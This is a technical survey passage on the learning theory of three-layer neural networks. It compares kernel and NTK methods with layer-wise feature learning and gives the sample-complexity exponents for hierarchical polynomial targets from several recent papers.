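Allen-Zhu and colleagues compared trained networks directly. Their inputs are random vectors of length 1 in only four dimensions, and there are two targets. The first is the function with three sines and a cosine from the section on the three-layer theorem. The second replaces both with steep tanh functions:

$$\big(\tanh8x_1+\tanh8x_2+\tanh8x_3-2\big)^2\tanh8x_4.$$

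The experiments compared three ways of training networks with one and two hidden layers: SGD on the hidden weights, the NTK of the same finite-width network, and training only the output layer. The last is also a kernel method, with the random hidden neurons as its features. Each method's reported result is its best test result from a search over learning rates and weight decay, with 800 passes through the data.

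The network with two hidden layers reached the lowest test error when SGD trained its hidden weights. It did better than both its own NTK and the trained network with one hidden layer. Training only the output layer gave much higher error, and the other kernels tested directly did worse still.

The first target is meant to bring out the difference between one and two hidden layers. The constants 3 and 7 make its two factors about equally complex, which gives the largest contrast according to the paper's theory. The second target is interesting because the complexity measures in the three-layer theorem are infinite for $\tanh8z$, as they are for $\tanh2z$. The experiments therefore suggest that the advantage extends beyond the smooth functions in the theorem, at least in four dimensions.

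### The kernel of a three-layer network

When a wide network stays close to its initialization, it behaves like its NTK, and in this regime the second hidden layer adds surprisingly little. Ju, Lin and Shroff (2022), in *On the Generalization Power of the Overfitted Three-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Model*, study the case where only the weights between the two hidden layers change. Their learner fits the training labels exactly, noise included, with the smallest possible change. The target has the form

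$$f(x)=\int K(x^\top z)\,g(z)\,d\mu(z),$$

where $K$ is the kernel at infinite width, $\mu$ is the uniform distribution on the sphere, and $g$ is a bounded function whose size measures how complicated the target is. With high probability, when both widths are much larger than $N$, the error at a new input is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N}+\left(\frac1{\sqrt{m_2}}+\Big(\frac{\log m_1}{m_1}\Big)^{1/4}+s\right)N^{\frac12+\frac2{d-1}}\sqrt{\log N},$$

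where $s$ is the root-mean-square label noise and the formula leaves out the size of $g$.

Without noise, the error bound falls as either hidden layer gets wider, until only a $1/\sqrt N$ term remains. It falls faster with the second layer's width, $m_2$, than with the first's, $m_1$. In simulations with 200 examples in three dimensions, widening the second hidden layer with the first fixed at 200 neurons also lowered the error more than the reverse. In high dimensions, the two width terms in the bound drop to $1/\sqrt N$ only when $m_2$ is of order $N^2$ and $m_1$ of order $N^4$, ignoring logarithms. With 1,000 examples, that is about a million neurons in the second hidden layer and a trillion in the first. With noise, the bound stays bounded as the network gets wider, but it grows with $N$, so it doesn't guarantee that more data helps.

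Without biases, the kernel with two hidden layers can learn all polynomials, while the kernel with one hidden layer can learn only even polynomials and linear functions. Ju, Lin and Shroff (2021), in *On the Generalization Power of Overfitted Two-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Models*, proved that for functions outside the learnable class, the error of this one-hidden-layer kernel stays above a positive limit however many neurons and examples there are. Adding biases to the one-hidden-layer network removes this restriction. Ju and colleagues cite two proofs from 2020 that, when all layers are trained, the kernel with two hidden layers has exactly the same function space as the kernel with one hidden layer and biases.

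The remaining difference is that the kernel with two hidden layers is less sensitive to the size of the bias. With one hidden layer, a common choice is to make the bias about as large as a typical input coordinate. In high dimensions this is negligible compared with the whole input vector, so the network behaves almost as if it had no bias. In a noiseless test on a cubic target with infinitely wide networks, this choice worked in 2 dimensions but did badly in 15. A bias as large as the whole input vector avoided the problem, and the kernel with two hidden layers did well with any of the bias choices.

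### Quadratic models

The NTK leaves out the part of the network where the two hidden layers work together. Suppose the on/off pattern of every ReLU neuron stays as it was at initialization, and write $D_1$ and $D_2$ for the diagonal matrices of zeros and ones that record it. Leaving out biases, the effect of changing $W$ by $W'$ and $V$ by $V'$ is

$$\underbrace{a^\top D_2V'D_1W^{(0)}x+a^\top D_2V^{(0)}D_1W'x}_{\text{linear, kept by the NTK}}\;+\;\underbrace{a^\top D_2V'D_1W'x}_{\text{quadratic}}.$$

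In the linear part, each layer's change multiplies only the other layer's random weights. In the quadratic part, the two changes multiply each other, so what one layer learns can build on what the other has learned. Allen-Zhu and colleagues base their three-layer theorem on the quadratic part, and the random signs in Algorithm 2 average out the linear part.

Quadratic models can need fewer examples than linear ones. For networks with one hidden layer, *Beyond Linearization* proved bounds that match those of the NTK in general and improve on them by a factor of $d$ under mild assumptions about the inputs. A polynomial of degree $p$ that depends on only a few directions then takes about $d^{p-1}$ examples to learn instead of $d^p$.

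A second hidden layer improves the exponent much more, even if it is random. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Hierarchical Learning*, passed the input through a fixed random hidden layer and trained a quadratic model on the result. For such polynomials with $p\ge4$, about $d^{\lceil p/2\rceil}$ examples are enough. The random neurons supply polynomials of degree up to about $p/2$, and the quadratic model multiplies them in pairs. For $d=100$ and $p=6$, the bound falls from $10^{10}$ to $10^6$ examples, ignoring constants. Both are upper bounds, so the true gap could be smaller. The improvement depends on going beyond the linear approximation, because if the trained part is an NTK instead of a quadratic model, the random layer doesn't help at all in the limit of infinite width.

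### A residual network that beats every kernel

Going beyond the NTK doesn't automatically mean beating all kernels. Allen-Zhu and Li acknowledge that other kernels can learn the targets in the three-layer theorem about as efficiently as the network does. To prove a real advantage, they changed both the target and the architecture. Their learner is a residual network, in which a shortcut carries the first hidden layer's output past the second:

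$$\text{out}(x)=A\big(h+\sigma(Uh+b_2)\big),\qquad h=\sigma(Wx+b_1).$$

The target has two parts,

$$H(x)=\mathcal F(x)+\alpha\,\mathcal G(\mathcal F(x)),$$

where $\mathcal F$ and $\mathcal G$ are small smooth networks with one hidden layer each and $\alpha$ is small. The base signal $\mathcal F$ is simple and makes up most of the output. The composite signal $\mathcal G(\mathcal F)$ is more complicated, but it is easy to compute for a network that already knows $\mathcal F$.

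Ordinary SGD with one fresh example per step learns $H$ to squared error $\delta$ from about $C_{\mathcal F}^2/\delta^2$ examples, for any distribution of inputs. Here $C_{\mathcal F}$ measures the complexity of $\mathcal F$ alone, so the bound doesn't depend on the complexity of the composition, which dominates the bound in the three-layer theorem. Suppose $\mathcal F$ consists of two linear functions of $d$ coordinates with outputs of ordinary size, and $\mathcal G$ is a polynomial of degree 10. For fixed $\alpha$, the number of examples is then of order $d$, whereas the three-layer theorem requires order $d^{10}$ to learn anything about the composite part.

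However, $\delta$ can't go below about $\alpha^4$. The first hidden layer can't represent the composite signal, so its version of $\mathcal F$ may be off by about $\alpha$. Passing that error through $\alpha\,\mathcal G$ changes the output by about $\alpha^2$, which is $\alpha^4$ in squared error. Learning this way requires training both layers at the same time. In a follow-up paper, Allen-Zhu and Li showed that, given enough examples, joint training can also correct the first layer's error, which removes the limit on $\delta$.

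To compare with kernels, take inputs that are random strings of $d$ signs, where $\mathcal F$ selects $k$ of the signs and $\mathcal G$ multiplies them together. The learner doesn't know which $k$ signs matter. Given $N$ training inputs, every kernel predictor is a linear combination of the $N$ functions $K(\cdot,x_n)$, which don't depend on the labels. There are $\binom dk$ possible products, all uncorrelated with each other, and an $N$-dimensional space can closely approximate only about $N$ of them. So if $N\le\binom dk/1000$, any kernel has a squared error above $\alpha^2/16$ on at least 99% of the targets. For $d=100$ and $k=10$, this bound applies to every training set of up to 17 billion examples.

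With $k$ constant and $\alpha$ of order $d^{-0.1}$, the residual network reaches error $\alpha^{3.9}$ from about $d^{1.8}$ examples, while a kernel can't get its error below $\alpha^2/16$ with $d^{0.9k}$ examples. The same counting argument applies to linear regression on any fixed list of features, so regression on a list long enough to succeed can take far more computation than training the network.

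In experiments with 30 input signs and $\alpha=0.3$, the base signal consisted of 15 products of two signs, and the composite signal multiplied four of these products. Only the residual network learned any of the composite signal, using 500 examples when all layers were trained or 1,000 when only the hidden layers were. Kernels and fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers learned none of it. When Allen-Zhu and Li made the base signal weaker than the composite one, the residual network failed too. Its advantage therefore depends on a target whose simple part can be learned first.

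The result doesn't apply to the three-layer networks in the central theorem, because fully connected networks failed here. Allen-Zhu and Li left open whether fully connected networks provably outperform kernels. Later work on hierarchical polynomials proved that they do for Gaussian inputs.

### Gradient training on a depth separation

Ren, Zhou and Ge (2023), in *Depth Separation with Multilayer Mean-Field Networks*, show that gradient training can learn a function that needs two hidden layers. Their target is $\sigma(1-\|x\|)$, a cone with its tip at the origin. Safran and colleagues proved in 2019 that, for a particular input distribution, no network with one hidden layer of polynomial width approximates this cone accurately.

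The learner has two hidden layers with a single number between them:

$$F(x)=\frac1{m_1}\sum_{i=1}^{m_1}\|w_i\|\,\sigma(w_i^\top x),\qquad f(x)=\frac1{m_2}\sum_{k=1}^{m_2}\sigma\big(v_kF(x)+b_k\big).$$

The averages are typical of mean-field analysis, which describes a very wide layer by the distribution of its neurons. The weights can move far from their starting values, unlike in the NTK regime. Ren and colleagues proved that a variant of gradient flow, the continuous-time version of gradient descent, brings the squared error below any $\varepsilon$. The required time and width $m_1$ are polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$, while $m_2$ can stay constant. The variant limits the size of the gradients because the inputs in Safran's distribution are occasionally enormous.

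The proof relies on symmetry. If the first-layer neurons point equally in all directions, $F(x)$ is exactly $\alpha\|x\|$ for some number $\alpha$, and training changes only $\alpha$. The second-layer neurons stay close together and act like a single neuron with weight $\bar v$ and bias $\bar b$. The three numbers $\alpha$, $\bar v$ and $\bar b$ therefore describe the whole network, which matches the target when $\bar v\alpha=-1$ and $\bar b=1$. A finite network is only approximately symmetric, and small deviations could grow exponentially during a long training run. To rule this out, Ren and colleagues show that the loss is approximately the error of the idealized symmetric network plus a penalty on the first layer's deviation from a multiple of $\|x\|$, so following the gradient shrinks this deviation.

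The theorem shows that training can find a function out of reach of one hidden layer, but it gives no sample complexity because the gradients come from the population risk. The architecture also encodes some knowledge of the target, since it passes a single number between the layers, which is just what this target needs. Because everything is symmetric, the first-layer neurons hardly have to change direction. They would have to if the target depended only on the part of $x$ in some unknown subspace, a case that Ren and colleagues leave open.

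## Sample counts when hidden layers learn features

Several theorems, unlike that of Ren, Zhou and Ge, give the number of examples as an explicit power of the input dimension $d$. Their targets have the form $f(x)=g(p(x))$, where $p$ is a polynomial in the $d$ input coordinates and $g$ is a function of one number. The learner trains one layer at a time. Its hidden layers first learn to compute the feature $p$, and the output layer then fits $g$. In the best cases, learning $g(p(x))$ takes about as many examples as learning $p$ alone.

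### What a kernel pays

A fixed kernel needs no fewer examples when the target is a composition. Wang, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks*, cite a lower bound by Ghorbani and colleagues showing that the NTK needs at least order $d^\ell$ examples, up to logarithms, to learn polynomials of degree $\ell$ when the inputs are uniform on a sphere. If $p$ has degree $k$ and $g$ has degree $q$, the composition $g \circ p$ has degree $kq$, so a kernel needs about $d^{kq}$ examples.

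Take, for example, $d=100$ and

$$p(x)=\frac{x_1x_2+x_3x_4+\dots+x_{99}x_{100}}{\sqrt{50}},\qquad g(z)=z^4+z-c,$$

where the constant $c$ makes the average label zero. Here $k=2$ and $q=4$. Learning $p$ takes about $d^2=10^4$ examples, whereas a kernel needs about $d^8=10^{16}$ to learn $g(p(x))$. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms, and the constants are not small. A quadratic form in 100 variables has 5,050 coefficients, and a polynomial of degree 8 has about $3.3\times10^{11}$ coefficients of the highest degree. Judged by the number of coefficients, then, the kernel needs about 65 million times as many examples, not a trillion times.

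### How the labels reveal the feature

With standard Gaussian inputs, a polynomial splits into parts of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on that are uncorrelated with each other. The building blocks are the Hermite polynomials, which begin $1$, $z$, $(z^2-1)/\sqrt2$. Write $\mathcal P_\ell f$ for the part of degree $\ell$. The feature $p$ must consist only of a part of degree $k$, as the one above does for $k=2$. Layer-wise training then relies on the approximation

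$$\mathcal P_k f\approx\mathbb E[g'(z)]\;p,\qquad z\sim N(0,1),$$

which means that the degree-$k$ part of the labels is a multiple of the feature itself.

The value of $p$ is close to Gaussian by the central limit theorem, because $p$ is a sum of many small independent terms. By Stein's lemma, $\mathbb E[z\,g(z)]=\mathbb E[g'(z)]$ for Gaussian $z$, so the labels are correlated with $p$ in proportion to the average slope of $g$. Most other polynomials of degree $k$ that are uncorrelated with $p$ are nearly jointly Gaussian with it. They are therefore nearly independent of $p$, since uncorrelated jointly Gaussian variables are independent. The labels depend only on $p$, so they have almost no correlation with these polynomials. Wang and colleagues use this argument as intuition and then prove the approximation by expanding $g(p(x))$ term by term. The error and the parts of the labels with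 degree below $k$ are both of order $1/\sqrt d$.

In the example, the average slope is $\mathbb E[4z^3+1]=1$, so the quadratic part of the labels is roughly $p$. This part is small. For Gaussian $z$, the variance of $z^4+z$ is 97, and the term $z$ contributes only 1. The remaining 99% of the variance acts as noise while the network learns $p$. If $g$ were just $z^4$, its average slope would be zero and the quadratic part of the labels would almost vanish, so this method would fail.

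### The first gradient step

The simplest version of the method is in *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks*. The inputs are uniform on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, and the feature is a quadratic form $p(x)=x^\top Ax$ with trace zero, scaled so that its variance is 1. The learner is

$$F(x)=\frac1{m_2}\sum_{k=1}^{m_2}a_k\,\sigma\big(\langle v_k,h(x)\rangle+b_k\big),\qquad h(x)=\rho(Wx),$$

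where $\sigma$ is ReLU, $\rho$ is the activation of the first hidden layer and $v_k$ is the $k$-th row of the matrix $V$ between the hidden layers. The first-layer weights $W$ are random and never change. At the start $V$ and the biases are zero and each $a_k$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$, so the output is zero.

Training begins with a single large gradient step on $V$. Since the network predicts zero everywhere, the gradient of the squared loss depends only on the labels and the first layer's outputs. Up to constants, the new weights are

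$$v_k=a_k\cdot\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,h(x_i).$$

Each entry measures how strongly one first-layer neuron correlates with the labels. All the rows are equal apart from their sign, so on a new input every neuron in the second hidden layer receives the same number, again apart from its sign:

$$\varphi(x)=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,K(x_i,x),\qquad K(x,x')=\frac1{m_1}\langle h(x),h(x')\rangle,$$

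where $\eta$ collects the step size and other constants. This is an average of the training labels, weighted by how similar each training input is to $x$.

Such averaging blurs fine detail because, with many examples and neurons, it multiplies the degree-$\ell$ part of the target by a factor of order at most $d^{-\ell}$. The target is an even function with mean zero, so its lowest-degree part has degree 2 and shrinks by a factor of order $d^{-2}$. The next part has degree 4 and shrinks by $d^{-4}$. For $d=100$, these factors are $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-8}$, so the result is almost purely quadratic. The approximation above also holds on the sphere, so this result is nearly a multiple of $p$.

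Kernel regression starts from the same similarities but has to undo the blurring to fit the higher parts, so the number of examples it needs depends on the smallest factor that matters. The gradient step doesn't undo the blurring, because the largest part is enough to recover $p$.

The number of examples needed depends on the activation $\rho$. The signal in $\varphi$ is of order $d^{-2}$. If $\rho$ has a constant or linear part, as ReLU does, the similarities $K$ are typically of order 1, and averaging over $N$ examples leaves a random error of order $1/\sqrt N$. This error is smaller than the signal only when $N$ exceeds $d^4$. Removing the constant and linear parts of $\rho$ lowers the typical similarity to order $1/d$ and the error to order $1/(d\sqrt N)$, so $N$ only has to exceed $d^2$. At $d=100$, this lowers the threshold from $10^8$ examples to $10^4$. Nichani, Damian and Lee first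 proved the $d^4$ result in 2023 and added the $d^2$ result in a revision of April 2025.

### Fitting the outer function

The learner then draws new random biases $b_k$ and trains only the output weights $a_k$, using $N$ fresh examples and weight decay. Since every second-layer neuron receives $\varphi(x)$ or $-\varphi(x)$, the network is now a piecewise linear function of the single number $\varphi(x)$, and the biases determine where it bends. Choosing the output weights is a convex problem with a one-dimensional input, so the number of examples needed doesn't depend on $d$, apart from logarithmic factors.

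For an outer function with slope at most 1 and an average slope that is not close to zero, the final squared error is at most of order

$$\frac{d^4}{N}+\frac{d^2}{m_1}+\frac1{m_2}+\frac1{\sqrt N}+\left(\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt d}\right)^{1/3},$$

up to logarithms, where $\kappa$ is $\sqrt d$ times the largest absolute eigenvalue of $A$. With the special activation, the first term becomes $d^2/N$. The first hidden layer needs more than about $d^2$ neurons, while the second can have a number that hardly grows with $d$. Both widths appear only in denominators, so widening the network doesn't increase the number of examples except through logarithms.

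The last term doesn't shrink with more data or more neurons. Even when all the eigenvalues have similar size, so that $\kappa$ is about 1, the term equals 0.46 at $d=100$ and falls to 0.1 only at $d=10^6$. The variance of $p$ is 1, so an error of 0.46 is large. When $g$ is a polynomial, a version of the result has a smaller last term.

The method also learns targets that defeat one hidden layer. Let $S$ be an unknown subspace with half as many dimensions as the input, and let $P_Sx$ be the part of $x$ that lies in it. The target is

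$$\sigma\big(2d^{-1/2}\|P_Sx\|^2-d^{1/2}\big)$$

minus its mean. To match the accuracy of the three-layer network here, a network with one hidden layer needs a width or a largest weight that is exponential in some power of $d$. The target closely resembles the subspace problem that Ren, Zhou and Ge left open.

### Features of higher degree

Wang and her co-authors extended the method to features of any fixed degree $k\ge2$, with standard Gaussian inputs. Their network passes a single number $G(x)$ from the first hidden layer to the second and adds a shortcut around the second:

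$$F(x)=G(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{m_2}c_i\,\sigma\big(a_iG(x)+b_i\big),\qquad G(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m_1}u_j\,\rho(w_j^\top x+s_j).$$

The activation $\rho$ is a polynomial of degree $k$, so $G$ is a polynomial of degree at most $k$. Training changes only the weights $u_j$ and $c_i$, which all start at zero. The learner first trains the $u_j$ for many steps on one data set, while the $c_i$ stay at zero. This fits the best degree-$k$ polynomial to the labels, and that polynomial is approximately a multiple of $p$. The learner then trains the $c_i$ on a second data set to fit $g$.

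Each stage is a form of kernel regression with fixed features, but the whole procedure is not, because the features in the second stage depend on what the network learned in the first. For a squared error of order $\varepsilon$ between $1/d$ and 1, the theorem requires, up to logarithms,

$$m_1\ge\frac{d^k}{\varepsilon},\qquad m_2=\frac1\varepsilon,\qquad N\ge\frac{d^k}{\varepsilon^3}$$

in each data set. The usual summary, that $d^k$ examples are enough, therefore applies when $\varepsilon$ falls only very slowly as $d$ grows. In the worked example, an error of 0.1 takes about $10^7$ examples instead of $10^4$, with 100,000 neurons in the first hidden layer and 10 in the second. A kernel still needs about $10^{16}$ examples.

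The bound on $N$ doesn't contain $m_1$. The first hidden layer can be arbitrarily wide as long as the weight decay increases in proportion to its width. The layer needs at least about $d^k$ neurons because its random features have to produce all polynomials of degree $k$, a space with about $d^k$ dimensions.

For quadratic features, $d^2$ examples match the information-theoretic limit. The original $d^4$ result used a single gradient step, in which random error can hide a signal of order $d^{-2}$. Training for many steps fits the quadratic completely, so $d^2$ examples can be enough.

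The feature has to be a sum of about $d$ terms of similar size, each depending on at most $k$ directions that are perpendicular to the directions of every other term. The running example meets this condition, as does a sum of Hermite polynomials in different coordinates. Wang and colleagues conjecture that $p$ only needs to have a single degree and a nearly Gaussian distribution. Choosing the activation also requires knowing $k$.

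Training in their experiments was closer to ordinary practice, with the Adam optimizer updating all the weights together. The feature was a sum of cubic Hermite polynomials with random signs, and the outer function was a multiple of $z^3$. For $d$ between 16 and 40, the test error came close to zero and the correlation between $G$ and the true feature approached 1 at roughly $d^3$ examples. For $d=40$, that is about 64,000 examples, whereas $d^{kq}=40^9$ is about $2.6\times10^{14}$. The network had $d^2$ neurons in the first hidden layer and 1,000 in the second, or about 70,000 parameters at $d=40$. That is only slightly more than the number of examples, so the experiments support the $d^3$ scaling but don't test a heavily overparameterized network.

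### Several features at once

If the target depends on several features, a single step from $V=0$ isn't enough, because it gives every neuron in the second hidden layer the same input. Fu, Nichani and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials of Multiple Nonlinear Features with Three-Layer Networks*, solve this for targets

$$f(x)=g\big(x^\top A_1x,\dots,x^\top A_rx\big),$$

with $r$ much smaller than $d$, inputs uniform on a sphere and a polynomial $g$ of degree $q$. They start the rows of $V$ at small random values and use an activation that equals $t^2$ near zero. The gradient then depends on each row's starting value. With a weight decay that exactly cancels the old weights, the step gives

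$$v_k^{\text{new}}\;\propto\;a_k\,M\,v_k^{\text{old}},\qquad M=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,h(x_i)h(x_i)^\top.$$

Each neuron multiplies the same matrix by a different random vector, so the neurons respond to different mixtures of the $r$ features. Together, the neurons contain enough information to recover all $r$ features. The output weights then fit $g$ on fresh data, as before.

The assumptions on $g$ are nearly the reverse of those for one feature. Its linear part must almost vanish, because otherwise one combination of the features would dominate the step. The network instead learns from the second derivatives of $g$, which must involve every feature. For example, the target can be the sum of the squared features, minus its mean. This information lies in the degree-4 part of the labels, so the first stage needs about $d^4$ examples. According to Fu and colleagues, this is nearly optimal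 for methods that learn features with one gradient step. A kernel needs about $d^{2q}$ examples, so the network's advantage begins at $q=3$.

The theorem requires a very wide first hidden layer. It applies from about $d^4$ neurons, but its error bound contains the term $\sqrt{d^6r^{q+1}/m_1}$, so making the bound small takes more than $d^6$ neurons, which is $10^{12}$ at $d=100$. The number of examples does not grow with the width of either hidden layer. The error bound also contains the term $r^{q+2}/d^{1/6}$, which shrinks only as $d$ grows. For two features and $q=4$, this term falls to 0.1 when $d$ is about $7\times10^{16}$. The theorem therefore shows how the bounds scale but gives no useful guarantee for any real data set.

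Once the network has the features, it can learn a different polynomial of the same features from about $r^q$ new examples, regardless of $d$. This requires some preprocessing of the original target. For three features and $q=4$, that is about 81 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The result is a simple model of transfer learning, in which training on one task reduces the number of examples needed for a related one.

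### Thresholds when all three layers learn

In the theorems so far, the first-layer weights stay random. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, train all three layers, on targets with Gaussian inputs that become simpler in two steps:

$$z=W^*x,\qquad p(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d^\nu}}\sum_{i=1}^{d^\nu}a_i^*P(z_i),\qquad f(x)=g(p(x)).$$

The matrix $W^*$ reduces the $d$ coordinates to $d^\nu$, with $\nu$ between 0 and 1. A polynomial $P$ of degree $k$ then acts on each of these, and a weighted sum combines the results into one number.

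The exponent $\log N/\log d$ measures the amount of data, since raising $d$ to this power gives $N$, the number of examples. For $d=100$, an exponent of 1.5 means 1,000 examples and an exponent of 2 means 10,000. In the limit of large $d$, the error drops at particular exponents and stays flat between them. At each drop, the learner either finds a smaller set of coordinates or has enough data to fit terms of the next degree in its current coordinates.

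Their main illustration has $\nu=1/2$, $g=\tanh$ and a $P$ that combines the second and third Hermite polynomials. The three types of learner behave as follows:

- A kernel works in all $d$ dimensions. It needs about $d^2$ examples to fit the quadratic part of the target and $d^3$ to fit the cubic part.
- A network with one hidden layer can find the $\sqrt d$ relevant directions with about $d^{1.5}$ examples. In the smaller space it can immediately fit a cubic, since $(\sqrt d)^3=d^{1.5}$. The next part has degree 6 and requires $d^3$ examples.
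- A network with two hidden layers finds the same directions at $d^{1.5}$, then combines them into $p(x)$ and fits the tanh as a function of one number. It can learn the whole target at this threshold.

The proof uses a separate training procedure for each layer. The first trains the first-layer weights, keeping each neuron's weight vector at length 1, in a number of steps polynomial in $\log d$. Each step uses a fresh batch of slightly more than $d^{1+\nu}$ examples, which is roughly the number of entries in $W^*$. One gradient step on the weights between the hidden layers, corrected for correlations between the first layer's outputs, then recovers $p$ from about $d^{k\nu}$ examples. Without the correction, it would need about $d^{2k\nu}$. Finally, regression on the output weights fits $g$ with a number of examples that can grow as slowly as any small power of $d$. The total number of examples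 is about the larger of $d^{1+\nu}$ and $d^{k\nu}$. Each hidden layer has slightly more than $d^{k\nu}$ neurons.

The theorem requires $a_i^*=1$ for every $i$ and excludes outer functions with Hermite parts of degree 2 to $k$. Tanh has a part of degree 3, so the proof does not cover the illustration with $k=3$. Dandi and colleagues expect that random weights $a_i^*$ or more gradient steps would make this restriction unnecessary. The average slope of $g$ must still be nonzero, and $P$ needs a quadratic part.

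Their simulations of this target, with a factor of 3 inside the tanh, followed the predicted pattern. Kernel regression needed about $d^2/2$ examples to beat random guessing and didn't do better than the quadratic approximation. Both kinds of network began to learn at around $d^{1.5}$ examples, and the three-layer network reached a lower error than the best possible for the network with one hidden layer. Training all layers together by ordinary backpropagation worked about as well as training them one after another. The overlap between the learned and true features also rose at around $d^{1.5}$ examples, though gradually, as expected at moderate $d$.

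The table compares the four theorems, omitting constants, logarithms and the dependence on accuracy. When there are several features, their number $r$ is fixed.

| Source | Inputs | Weights trained, in order | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* | Uniform on a sphere | Between hidden layers (one step), then output | $d^2$ | Constant | $d^4$, or $d^2$ with a special activation |
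| Wang and colleagues | Gaussian | Out of first hidden layer (many steps), then output | $d^k$ | Constant | $d^k$ |
| Fu and colleagues | Uniform on a sphere | Between hidden layers (one step), then output | $d^6$ | Constant | $d^4$ |
| Dandi and colleagues | Gaussian | First layer, between hidden layers (one step), then output | $d^{k\nu}$ | $d^{k\nu}$ | Larger of $d^{1+\nu}$ and $d^{k\nu}$ |

### The cost of sharper exponents

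The distribution-free theorem of Allen-Zhu and colleagues also covers functions of a quadratic feature. For a polynomial $g$ of degree $q$, *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* puts that theorem's bound at order $d^{q+1}$ samples. In the example with $d=100$ and $q=4$, that is $10^{10}$, compared with $10^{16}$ for a kernel and $10^4$ for the best layer-wise result. The $10^{10}$ figure leaves out the enormous constants in the distribution-free bound. The older theorem improves on the kernel, but its exponent grows with the degree of $g$, whereas the layer-wise exponent depends only on the feature.

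The sharper exponent comes with much stronger assumptions. The inputs must be Gaussian or uniform on a sphere, because the argument that only one polynomial correlates with the labels depends on the input distribution. The labels must equal $g(p(x))$ exactly, and both $p$ and $g$ must meet special conditions. The distribution-free theorem doesn't restrict the inputs or labels in this way.

Nichani, Damian and Lee prove a more general theorem behind their examples. It applies to any target with moderate tails and to a broad family of light-tailed input distributions. The theorem bounds the error by how closely a smooth function of $\varphi(x)$ can match the target. If the target lacks the right structure, no such function matches it closely, so the bound gives little information.

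These results are consistent with the hardness results for networks with two hidden layers, because the targets here were already tractable. For fixed $k$ and $q$, even a kernel learns them in polynomial time, and feature learning lowers the exponent.

### Counting the parameters of the features

Learning several quadratic features may not require on the order of $d^4$ examples, since each feature has only about $d^2/2$ coefficients. *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) studies targets with $d^\nu$ features, each a random polynomial of degree $k$ in Gaussian inputs. A quadratic form combines the features into one number, and a function $g$ turns this number into the label. The features have on the order of $d^{k+\nu}$ coefficients in total, and the predicted number of examples is of the same order.

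Their procedure replaces gradient descent with explicit calculations:

1. Compute all the degree-$k$ Hermite polynomials of each input. For $d=100$ and $k=2$ there are 5,050.
2. Average the products of all pairs of these polynomials, weighted by the labels and with a correction for their mean. This gives a matrix with about $d^k$ rows.
3. Find the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues stand out from the rest. Their span should be close to that of the true features.
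4. Repeat the calculation with the recovered features to find the quadratic form.
5. Fit $g$ by regression on the resulting number.

A rough calculation suggests why this can need fewer examples than the single gradient step for several features, which uses a very similar matrix. With quadratic features, the matrix has about $d^2$ rows and columns, and each entry has a random error of order $1/\sqrt N$. The gradient step multiplies a random vector by the matrix, which combines the errors from all $d^4$ entries. The resulting error is of order $d^2/\sqrt N$, which is smaller than the signal only if $N$ exceeds $d^4$. The effect on eigenvectors depends on the most that the error can stretch any vector, which is only a factor of order $d/\sqrt N$, so $d^2$ examples are enough for a fixed number of features. With $d^\nu$ features, the signal's eigenvalues are smaller by a factor of $d^{\nu/2}$,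 so the number of examples needed rises to $d^{2+\nu}$.

The complete result is still a conjecture. In the November 2026 version, Tabanelli and colleagues prove that the matrix, restricted to the true features, has the expected form for $\nu<1/3$. They also prove that the quadratic form can be estimated if the true features are already known. There is still no proof that the leading eigenvectors recover the features.

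Experiments support the conjecture, including for larger $\nu$. With quadratic features, $\nu=1/2$ and $d$ between 80 and 140, both the error and the match with the true features changed near $d^{2.5}$ examples. For $d=100$ that is 100,000 examples, about twice the 50,500 coefficients of the ten features, whereas a kernel needs about $10^8$ examples. With a million examples, exactly ten eigenvalues were clearly separated from the rest. Results were similar when $g$ was a tanh instead of the identity. However, the procedure works directly with Hermite polynomials, so these results don't show that a network trained by gradient descent would need as few examples.

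### Deeper hierarchies

Two results from January 2026 go beyond two hidden layers. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) studies labels that generate their inputs through a simple grammar. The label is a single symbol, which a rule replaces with a string of $s$ symbols. Further rules replace each of those with a string of $s$ symbols, and so on for $L$ levels. Every symbol has $\mu$ possible replacements, all equally likely to be chosen. The learner sees only the label and the final string of $s^L$ symbols.

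They proved that a convolutional network with $L$ layers can learn such a grammar from about $\mu^L$ examples, up to a small correction to the exponent. The network has polynomial width, and gradient descent trains its layers in order, starting at the input. Earlier experiments and heuristic arguments suggest that a shallow network needs about $\mu^{s^L}$ examples, but nobody has proved this. For $s=2$, $L=5$ and $\mu=4$, the inputs have 32 symbols and the two sample counts are 1,024 and about $1.8\times10^{19}$.

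Layer-wise training works here because, once the hidden symbol is fixed, the choice among its replacements is random and independent of the label. Different replacements for the same symbol therefore carry the same information about the label, and a layer that learns how strongly each short string correlates with each label will respond to them in the same way. Its outputs can stand in for the hidden symbols, so the next layer's task is the same but with a string $s$ times shorter. The theorem assumes that no string can come from two different symbols, and that different symbols have distinguishable correlations with the label. The network's architecture also builds in part of the data's structure by grouping inputs into blocks of the correct length $s$.

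Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, allows much deeper hierarchies and any distribution of inputs on a cube, but requires much more informative labels. Every training example comes with $n$ yes-or-no labels. The simplest are thresholds of low-degree polynomials in the input, and each of the others is a similar function of simpler labels. For a picture of a car, the simplest labels might indicate dark regions, later ones wheels and windows, and the last one the car. The learner is given all these labels but not the dependencies between them.

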